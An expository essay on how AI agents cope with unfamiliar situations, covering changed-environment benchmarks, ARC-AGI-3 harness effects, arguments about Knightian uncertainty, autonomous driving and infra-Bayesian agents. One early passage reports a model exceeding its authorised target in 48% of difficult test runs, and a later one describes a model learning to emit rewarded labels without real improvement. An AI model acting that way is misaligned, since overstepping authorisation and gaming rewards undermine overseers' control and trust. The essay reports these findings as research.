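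The same model can adapt to a change in one run and fail to adapt in another, so a model that can solve a problem may still fail when it has only one attempt. In one task, the agent had to start a server in the background, but AGNI blocked nohup, the command agents normally use for this. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it met the same error and kept issuing commands that contained nohup until the attempt failed.

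Models that adapted poorly also gave up sooner. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or partly failed step in 31% of runs, compared with 11% to 14% for the top three models. Those three took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on familiar ones, while the three weakest took less than one extra turn.

Persistence is a fault, however, when it leads an agent to do more than it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor Astra never did.

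### More reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning before acting, and users can set how much they reason. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. The adaptation gap shrank by 11 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 4 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

Kimi-2.6 did best at medium reasoning effort, passing 74.7% of changed tasks. At high effort it passed 70.8%, and its gap grew from 18 points to 21. That drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign the extra reasoning helped. Without reasoning, Kimi-2.6 still passed 65.5% of changed tasks, more than GPT-5.4-mini did at high effort.

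### Ignoring a useful discovery

AGNI's changes are obstacles, so a model that ignores the evidence usually fails. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether agents use a surprise that would help them. For each task, they planted a complete solution in a place where the agent was likely to come across it. In two of the three benchmarks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In the third, AppWorld, where agents manage simulated emails and calendars, it was a command listed on the help page.

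On Terminal-Bench, the three models tested saw the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, the command returned the complete solution to the task, according to its description. GPT-OSS-120B read that description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%.

In the Terminal-Bench runs where GPT-OSS-120B saw such a file, it used the file 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. Using the file could count as cheating, which might be a good reason to leave it alone, but if that were the main reason, more reasoning would probably have made agents use it less. In AppWorld, the model's use of the file stayed near zero at every level of effort.

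Engländer and colleagues found that giving agents a file editor in addition to the command line raised their success on software tasks but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing without first examining what is there, which would be a disadvantage of a well-practised routine when an agent first encounters something new.

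Narrow training had a similar effect, making a model more reliable at the usual approach but leaving it with fewer alternatives. With a solution planted in the environment, a model trained on AppWorld tasks solved them in 44.2% of attempts, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. But the AppWorld-trained model used the planted solution less often, and it solved 65.8% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 69.0% for the broadly trained model.

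*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that the main problem comes earlier, when agents explore too little to understand their environment. This happens because developers usually optimise them to finish tasks in few steps. The finding is compatible with that of Engländer and colleagues, who placed the solution where their agents would come across it in a normal run, without much exploration.

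### Training on changed environments

If agents fail because they rarely practise under changed conditions, training on such conditions should help. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times and is trained to act more as it did in the better attempts.

The experiment compared three training sets of 8,000 tasks each. The first contained only ordinary tasks. The second contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 different tasks. The third contained ordinary and changed versions of the same 4,000 tasks. The test tasks were the Endless Terminals pairs, none of which appeared in training.

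| Training | Success on familiar tasks | Success on changed tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| The same tasks in ordinary and changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Ordinary training raised the model's success rates on both familiar and changed tasks but widened the gap between them. The model passed about one changed task for every five familiar ones both before and after this training. When the training set included changed environments, it passed about one for every two. This was a large improvement from the same number of training tasks, although the gap in percentage points only returned to its size before any training.

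Training without changed environments also helped. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary tasks with ECHO, a method that also teaches the model to predict what the computer will print after each command. It then passed 26.3% of the changed tasks, nearly as many as when it was trained on changed environments with GRPO. Learning how computers normally respond may help the model notice when one responds differently and understand why. But ECHO raised success on familiar tasks even more, to 68.7%, which left a gap of 42.4 points.

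Singh and colleagues also had the model label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction after training on paired tasks raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with the instruction from the start raised success to 37.9%.

Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model when, after a failure, it labelled its next step as diagnosing or revising and then tried a new fix. The model came to use one of these labels within two commands after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%. The model had learned to produce the labels and try new fixes without getting better at finding the cause.

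### How new the changes are

GPT-5.5 generated the changes for both training and testing, using the same four categories and the same prompt, which lists examples such as decoy files, missing tools and altered permissions. The test tasks were new but involved the same kinds of change as the training tasks. A model that encountered a blocked program in training may have learned to check for blocked programs, which would help it in a test where AGNI blocks a different one.

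That habit is useful, and real computers have blocked programs too. But the gain from 11.1% to 29.5% shows improvement only on new instances of familiar kinds of change. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a separate source, success on changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%, and those changes also came from the same generator. A harder test would leave a whole category of change out of training. For example, researchers could train a model on moved files, missing tools and restricted permissions, then test it on commands that run normally but return different results.

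The larger models' training data probably described many of these conditions. A GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of the changes in the three test collections as clearly realistic or better, meaning that practitioners would recognise them from real deployments. People have been writing online about text encodings and file permissions for decades. The changes still broke an assumption behind the model's first plan, and the model still had to connect what it observed with what it had learned in training. But it did not have to come up with an entirely new explanation, as a robot would if it had no information about revolving doors and encountered one.

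### Games without instructions

AGNI changes one thing and leaves most of the environment as the model expects, whereas in *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small video games, the player has to work out almost everything. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player is not told what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, and rely on basic ideas such as objects that persist, collide or fall.

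Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers treat two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Of the 135 games, *Schema* (2026) counts 25 as public, 55 as semi-private for official evaluations, and 55 as private for competitions.

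The score measures how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25% on that level and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Reasoning between actions is free. The early, clumsy actions count in full, so unlike most of the novelty benchmarks, *ARC-AGI-3* does measure what it costs an agent to learn during its first contact with a game. The first level counts least, however, because later levels carry more weight.

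Accounts of the human baseline differ. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best result among ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defined it as the median number of actions among the players who completed the level, which is easier to meet.

According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent in these games can restart the current level at any time, and the restart counts as one action. An agent that ruins its position therefore loses some efficiency but can always try again, unlike a robot jammed between two wings of a door.

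When the benchmark launched in March, every leading model scored below 1%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, gives GPT-5.5's score as 0.43%. The same model passed 74.5% of the changed tasks from Endless Terminals. It evidently finds fixing one broken assumption in a familiar environment much easier than learning an unfamiliar environment from scratch, though some of the difference is due to how the games were run.

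### Why one model has two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry notes it writes for itself from one step to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, Astra's private reasoning carries over between steps, and the software condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

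| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%.

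Since the model and the games are the same in both columns, the difference must come from what the harness preserves. A delivery robot that forgot everything after each push on the door except what it had written on a card might record that the glass moved left, but not why it pushed there or what it planned to try next. A robot that kept its whole train of thought wouldn't have to guess in advance which details would matter. This may be why reasoning effort makes little difference in the Provider Adapter, where even Astra's lowest score is 96.7%.

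Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. It scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with those settings.

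The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, and on it Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. The Provider Adapter is more informative for judging how well a system can adapt when it keeps a full record of its first encounter. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers general-purpose settings acceptable if they are available to all users of a company's models and were not developed for *ARC-AGI-3*.

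He rules out harnesses built around the benchmark itself, and an earlier result supports him. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had written by hand for one known game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had already learned how the known game worked, so the model did not have to discover this itself.

Astra's results go well beyond that. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and does not claim that the result amounts to general intelligence. But the result is strong evidence that a language model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world on its first visit, as long as it keeps its reasoning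 and can restart after a mistake.

### How new the games are

Developers cannot train on the semi-private games directly, but they have been able to make similar games since the format became public. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the model had trained on many such puzzles.

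There is some evidence of the same problem with the new games. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning then tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it was probably recognising a familiar kind of game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained the model on.

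## Whether robustness to the unforeseen can be trained

Part of Opus 5's success in unfamiliar games may come from practice on similar ones. Lehman and colleagues argue more generally that there is no particular reason why practice on anticipated situations should prepare an agent for unanticipated ones. They add that today's methods consist almost entirely of such practice. Their argument depends on a distinction that economists have disputed for a century.

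### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes independently proposed a similar idea the same year. A company with records of 10,000 office doors can estimate the chance that the next one will stick, so a stuck door is a risk. The company has no records of a kind of door that an architect will invent in five years, and can't even list it as a possibility.

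Milton Friedman rejected the distinction. "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event," he wrote, in a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote. One defence of this view starts from what people would pay for insurance. If the company would pay up to £20 for a policy that pays out £1,000 when its robot meets a door it can't handle, it is acting as though the probability were 2%. It has to accept or refuse the policy at any given price, so its choices imply a number even if it has no records to base one on.

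Lehman and colleagues reply that nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." They add their own example of a caveman trying to estimate when someone will invent the graphics processor.

Someone on Friedman's side could answer that reserving some probability for "something else" is enough. Suppose the robot that knows only doors that open with a push or a pull gives 69% to a push, 30% to a pull and 1% to something else. Once both have failed, the 1% becomes 100%. The robot now has a good reason to stop and call the depot, which it lacked when its two known options added up to 100%. A probability for the unforeseen can also help a company decide how much insurance to buy. But the robot can't use "something else" to predict what will happen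 if it slides the door, walks round with it, or waits, so it can't tell which of these to try.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that an open world keeps producing kinds of situations that nobody anticipated. Billions of people invent products, rules and fashions, and each invention changes everyone else's surroundings. Ordinary events also combine in odd ways. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a trailer carrying traffic lights, which can confuse a self-driving car but not a person.

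Next, they argue that the mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out such situations. Robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for changes in its environment, but a researcher usually has to specify how much the transition function or the rewards might vary. An agent trained this way might handle a door with a stiffer hinge but not a revolving door. The discount factor also gives little weight to slow consequences. With γ = 0.999 and ten decisions a second, a reward 17 minutes away counts for about 0.004% of its full value, so a robot has almost no reason to prevent motor wear that would matter only next year. Researchers have extended the mathematics in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues object that nearly every extension still requires someone to quantify in advance what might change.

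The third premise is that a neural network produces an action for any input, but training shapes its output only for inputs like those in the data. For inputs far from the data, such as the unfamiliar mushroom, there is no theoretical reason to expect a sensible action. The action may still be sensible, though. The legged robot trained on hard ground had no guarantee of being able to walk across a foam mattress, but it did.

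If the world can always produce another kind of situation, designers can't cover every kind by adding cases to the training set. This fourth premise follows from the first. How much it matters depends on how often the missing cases occur.

The last premise is that evolution has no foresight and no mathematical definition of risk, yet it has produced organisms that cope with the unforeseen. Lehman and colleagues use this to show that robustness is possible without a formal theory.

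They add that training can make an agent more fragile. An aircraft that carries only enough fuel for its journey has a slight advantage on a normal day but lacks the flexibility it needs when something goes wrong. Similarly, if spare battery charge slows a delivery robot by 1% and no training delivery ever needs it, training will favour robots that set out with just enough charge. They give the 2007 mortgage crisis as an example from finance. Lenders relied on models in which large numbers of risky loans could not default together, and lent heavily as a result.

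### Two strategies

Lehman and colleagues call the dominant approach "anticipate-and-train". Designers collect varied problems, add others they think might arise, train one policy until it handles them all, and deploy it. When it fails, they add the failure to the collection and train again.

The alternative is "diversify-and-filter". A process keeps generating different ways of coping, and new situations eliminate those that don't work. Besides evolution, the paper gives science and market competition as examples. It credits evolution's robustness to four mechanisms that work together. Lineages have to persist over long periods, which removes fragile ones. Organisms keep diversifying, so events always test many approaches. Each adaptation changes the surroundings of other organisms, which creates new situations for them. Almost anything about an organism can change, including the way it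 learns, whereas a trained agent's learning algorithm usually stays as its designers wrote it.

Filtering can work even when nobody knows which habits are good or what new situations are coming. Suppose a company sends out 1,000 robots, half of whose habits get them through any new type of door 90% of the time, while the other half get through 50% of the time. The company scraps every robot that fails. After ten new types of door, about 175 robots remain, and nearly all belong to the better half. The average chance of getting through an eleventh type has risen from 70% to about 90%.

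The company has also lost about 825 robots. If every robot had the same 70% chance of surviving each type, about 28 would have survived all ten, and their chance of surviving the eleventh would still be 70%. Filtering improves robustness only if the habits that help with one novelty also tend to help with the next. Lehman and colleagues rely on the same condition when they appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that a long-lasting, adaptable solution is likely to last longer than an untested one. The effect doesn't guarantee survival, since trilobites died out after more than 200 million years.

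### What the zebra mussel shows

People noticed the zebra mussel's spread through the Great Lakes because it clogged their pipes, so it is a selected example of success. Under the tens rule, a rough rule of thumb in ecology, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. That implies about a hundred introductions for every species as troublesome as the zebra mussel. Actual rates vary widely, and some groups of animals do much better, but counts can also miss many failed arrivals because they leave few traces. A policy that worked in one new environment out of ten would not be considered robust.

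This weakens the claim that evolution "routinely" produces organisms that thrive far from home, but not the claim that it sometimes does. The lakes also had most of what a mussel's way of life depends on, including fresh water, plankton to filter and hard surfaces to cling to. Even a water intake pipe, which the people who study mussels would see as a new object, is for the mussel another hard surface with food flowing past.

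Filtering also works on populations, so a lineage can be robust even if most of its members die at their first encounter with something new, as in the fleet where three robots out of a hundred got through the door. If a founding group of mussels releases a million larvae and only one in ten thousand survives, a hundred still settle and establish the species.

The better evidence for Lehman and colleagues' argument is the behavioural rules that filtering leaves in each animal. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice fear open spaces. Mammals generally react to possible threats quickly and with many false alarms, because a needless escape does far less harm than a missed predator. These rules don't depend on identifying the threat, so a toad can avoid a lawnmower even though none of its ancestors ever met one. They can also fail badly, as when a hedgehog rolls into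 a ball in front of a car, using a defence that served its ancestors well.

### Selection inside one individual

In the 2026 version of *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon suggest how selection might help an individual after all. They start from a critique by David Abel and two colleagues, who identified three "dogmas" in the field: researchers model the environment in detail but have no comparable theory of the agent, they treat learning as a search that ends when it finds a solution, and they assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single number, the reward.

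Hamidi and Deacon reply to the second dogma that adaptation has two parts. Optimisation improves performance on a known problem, and a separate search for novelty produces new solutions and even new goals. In evolution, species escape competition by finding new niches, change one another's environments, and need only survive and reproduce, not be the best at anything. Hamidi and Deacon argue that optimisation handles known unknowns and the search for novelty handles unknown unknowns. They take this last point from Lehman and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

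Hamidi and Deacon's most useful example is the immune system. The body produces a huge variety of immune cells by partly random recombination of DNA, then multiplies those that happen to recognise an invader. It can therefore respond to substances that neither the individual nor any of its ancestors has encountered. This is diversify-and-filter within a single lifetime, and it works because the body can survive losing the cells that don't help. Hamidi and Deacon also discuss theories in which patterns of brain activity compete in a similar way, but they say they haven't shown how such a process would arise in the brain.

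A robot could do something similar if it had somewhere to fail without much harm. It could generate a hundred plans for getting through a revolving door, test them in an internal simulation and keep the best. But the simulation would have to reproduce how the door behaves, and a robot that knew enough to build such a simulation would have little trouble with the door itself. An agent working in software has an advantage because it can often copy the real environment and test its plans in the copy.

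The objection to the third dogma concerns goals with a limit, such as finding food while keeping the risk of death within a budget. Suppose the delivery robot must keep its chance of getting stuck to 1% or less. A short route takes two minutes with a 2% risk, and a long one takes ten minutes with no risk. The short route exceeds the limit, but choosing between them by coin toss gives a 1% risk and an average of six minutes. The best permitted policy is therefore random. No single reward can make that coin toss better than both routes, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between the expected rewards of its parts. The objection is sound about what rewards can express, and it matters for failing safely, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on rewards will handle new situations badly.

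### Driving in a new country

Lehman and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it seemed "exceedingly ambitious" to train a driving policy only on American data and use it in the United Kingdom without further training. People who learned to drive in America regularly drive in the United Kingdom, though uncomfortably.

Driving in Britain is a poor example of Knightian uncertainty. British road rules are public, so a designer could anticipate nearly all the differences by reading them, including that traffic keeps to the left. The example does test whether a policy can handle a large change without practice, and several companies have now produced evidence on that.

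Wayve, a British start-up, first tested its driving model in the United States without local training, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. It then added 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, and the model's performance became comparable to its performance in Britain. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the result more cautiously as "approaching" British performance, and lists right turns on red and merging onto freeways among the things the model had to learn. All these figures come from Wayve. If the model needed the extra data to match its British performance, it performed worse when it first arrived. Someone who drives for an hour a day would need more than 16 months to accumulate 500 hours. A tourist has to manage immediately, but has decades of other experience to draw on.

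Wayve later used one model in many places without retraining it. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports driving in 90 cities in 90 days across Europe, North America and Asia, for more than 10,000 hours in total. Wayve's own fleets had collected training data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and carmakers and other partners supplied more. For 47% of the cities, Wayve had only sparse data from partners, and for 14%, or about 13 cities, it had none.

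Those 13 cities are the closest to a first encounter, but a new city is not necessarily in a new country. By early 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve. The fund says that "zero-shot" here means without fine-tuning for each city, and that the training data came from more than 70 countries. This is impressive evidence for broad training, but the setup is nearly the opposite of the test Lehman and colleagues proposed, in which the policy has seen only one country.

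A person supervised all 10,000 hours of driving. When a supervisor takes the wheel at a difficult junction, the journey still ends safely, so the number of hours and cities is weak evidence of how often the model would have failed alone. It would be more useful to compare the rate of interventions per hour in the cities without training data with the rate in London.

Wayve still uses supervisors, even at home in London. It and Uber opened the city's first public robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, with authorisation for 15 cars. Wayve had been testing on London's roads since 2018, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* (2026). During a demonstration two days before the launch, the supervisor briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Neither company could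 give a date for removing the supervisors.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, prepares for each new place before launching there. In Germany, it will first map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It is also testing in London, where it has yet to carry passengers.

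The companies have made moving to a new country much less work. It used to take extensive re-engineering, and Wayve can now do it in weeks. None of this evidence shows a car from one country driving alone in another on its first day, so the prediction of January 2025 still stands for cars without supervisors. But driving in a new country, which seemed exceedingly ambitious then, has become fairly ordinary for cars with a supervisor on board and training data from many countries.

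### When every copy meets the same surprise

A company usually installs the same policy in every car, so a gap in that policy's training affects the whole fleet. Lehman and colleagues point out that training normally scores one agent at a time and so doesn't account for this shared risk.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, one car fails per day on average, and a day with ten or more failures happens about once every 25,000 years. Now suppose the cars fail only in a kind of freak weather that covers the whole city one day in 1,000. Each car still fails once every 1,000 days on average, but all 1,000 fail on the same day.

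Asking for help works badly when many agents need it at once. If a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and all 1,000 driverless cars call the control room, 20 operators who spend three minutes on each car will need two and a half hours to answer them all. The operators may have coped easily for years because the calls had come one at a time.

Waymo's experience with roadworks shows a milder form of the problem. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the company recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because a software fault could lead them into closed construction zones on motorways. After the recall, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a single day. California then banned Waymo's cars from its motorways, and the company suspended all its motorway rides in the United States.

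Three cars are a small sample, and they weren't independent tests because they followed one another into the same site. Roadworks are also among the most foreseeable hazards on a motorway. Still, the case shows that cars running identical software can repeat a mistake before anyone corrects it, and that a single weakness can halt a service in many cities. It also shows that anticipating a hazard and issuing a recall may not be enough to remove it. The cars may still be safe on average, and Waymo claims a 95% reduction in crashes that cause serious injury.

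If the company ran ten different policies on 100 cars each, and each policy failed in different conditions, no single event would stop more than 100 cars. Such events would happen ten times as often, so the average number of stopped cars would stay the same, and engineers would have ten policies to check. This diversity would protect the service, much as variation protects a species, but the passengers in the affected cars would be no better off.

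### How much is left to be new

The most obvious reply to Lehman and colleagues is that sufficiently broad training leaves little that is truly unfamiliar. They concede much of this, accepting that training on something as large as the internet captures a wide range of useful behaviour, and that in many everyday situations an agent may never need to handle unknown unknowns. They also note that a language model's training text includes discussions of uncertainty, which might help if someone prompts the model to use them.

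This reply is weaker for large fleets. Suppose that after broad training, only one delivery in 100,000 involves something truly new. A robot that makes one delivery a day will meet such a case about once in 274 years, but a company with 10,000 of these robots will meet one about every ten days. A customer with one robot can reasonably ignore the problem, but the company can't, especially if the same new thing affects many robots at once.

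Lehman and colleagues linked language models' difficulty with the ARC puzzles to the models' blindness to unknown unknowns, though they acknowledged that what models fail at keeps changing. GPT-6 Astra has since completed nearly all of the games in *ARC-AGI-3* when its reasoning carried over between steps. This result counts against their argument, though practice on similar games may explain part of it.

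Another reply is that practice with many kinds of change may teach habits that work for other kinds. An agent might learn to test a door gently, compare the result with what it expected, and keep a way back, whatever the type of door. The evidence for such transfer is limited so far. Training in AGNI's changed environments nearly tripled a small model's success on new changes, but these were of the same general kinds as the changes in its training.

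Evolution offers some support for this reply. It has no foresight, so it too shaped today's organisms only on situations that had already occurred. If a toad's caution helps it avoid lawnmowers, then habits formed in the past can transfer to something unforeseen. The same could be true of habits an agent learned from a long list of training problems.

Lehman and colleagues would point out that evolution tests each way of life on situations that arise after it has appeared, with no chance to practise, whereas an agent in training usually meets the same problems repeatedly. Designers could copy evolution's order by giving each agent a single attempt at a kind of change it had never met, keeping the agents that did best, and moving on to another kind. The paper suggests similar experiments, such as training many different solutions to an ordinary task and discarding those that fail on unusual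 cases, or feeding language models their data in the order in which people produced it.

If designers or a language model write the unusual cases, the agent still trains on anticipated cases, though perhaps a far wider range of them. If the cases come from the real world, the agent's failures have real consequences. Simulated worlds in which agents create problems for one another might avoid both difficulties, and artificial life researchers have tried for decades to build them. Lehman and colleagues say that nobody has yet built one that keeps producing new complexity as life on Earth has. They also know of no study of whether agents from such worlds cope better with the unforeseen. The evidence for their preferred strategy therefore comes from the history of life, without a comparable result in a machine.

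### A formal agent for Knightian uncertainty

Lehman and colleagues also suggest that the ability to handle unknown unknowns may lie beyond precise mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, is an attempt to formalize at least part of that ability. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent.

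A Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of worlds, Ψ, without saying how likely each one is. It scores a policy by the world in which that policy does worst:

value = min over a in Ψ of (λ × E[f] + b)

Here f is the total reward, E[f] is its expected value in one world, and λ is the weight of that world. The offset b is the value of possibilities that observation has since ruled out. Because the calculation includes that value, a plan the agent chose at the start remains the best one later. The agent picks the policy with the highest score. If the set contains only one element, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian, as Aryal and colleagues confirmed in a test.

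Aryal and colleagues then gave the agent two levers to choose between. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Any mechanism may set these probabilities, including one that changes them at every step or works against the agent. The agent always chooses the second lever, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout per pull, compared with 0.3 for the first. At worst, its expected loss is 0.3 per pull relative to the better lever, while always choosing the first could lose 0.5. They acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also choose the second lever.

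The agent's guarantee holds even for mechanisms that nobody has imagined, as long as the payout probabilities stay within the stated ranges.

In a more demanding test, one lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. Some worlds are safe, but in risky ones the 70% lever occasionally causes a catastrophic loss of 1,000 points. The published losses imply that each run lasts 100 pulls and that each pull of the dangerous lever has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Regret in the table is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows everything about its world.

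| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with accurate beliefs and far better than one with badly wrong beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret, so it chose that lever almost every time. If the medians are typical losses, more than about 6% of worlds must be risky for it to do better than the Bayesian that expects 1%.

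The designers had included the trap in both agents' hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian agent had a description of risky worlds but no probability for them. If the designers had left those worlds out of its set, its calculation would not have included the danger of the better lever. The agent can therefore act without probabilities, which is part of what Knight meant by uncertainty, but it still needs a description of the worlds it might face.

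Putting every possible world into the set wouldn't help. Any action ends in disaster in some possible world, so every action would get the same terrible score. The set has to be wide enough to include the real world and narrow enough that some actions score better than others. Whoever chooses it must again anticipate what the agent might encounter. The tests were also very small, with a choice between two options and no sequence of states to move through. Aryal and colleagues list larger problems and decisions with several steps as future work.

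### Results that would count against each side

Critics and defenders of broad training could each dismiss any evidence against their position. A critic can say that an agent succeeded only because the situation wasn't truly new, and a defender can say that an agent failed because it needed more data. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as new for a particular agent.

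The claim that training on anticipated changes can't produce robustness to unforeseen ones would be hard to defend if an agent trained this way kept passing tests that involved kinds of change entirely absent from its training. The tests would have to cover many such kinds, and the agent would have to do nearly as well as on matched familiar tasks, with one attempt at each test and no warning. In driving, the equivalent would be a policy trained only on American roads that needed a supervisor no more often in its first week in Britain than it did in America.

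Broad training would look inadequate if more data kept improving success on new examples of familiar kinds but not on kinds left out of training. It would look even less adequate if a diversify-and-filter method did better on the omitted kinds with the same computing budget. If that method did no better, the appeal to evolution would lose most of its practical value, even if its account of biology were correct.

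Researchers could use changes in the world as test cases. They could freeze an agent, wait a year, and then try it on products, road layouts and software that didn't exist when its training ended. None of these could have been in the training data, so nobody could dispute that they were new to the agent, though people could still argue about how much each one resembled something older.
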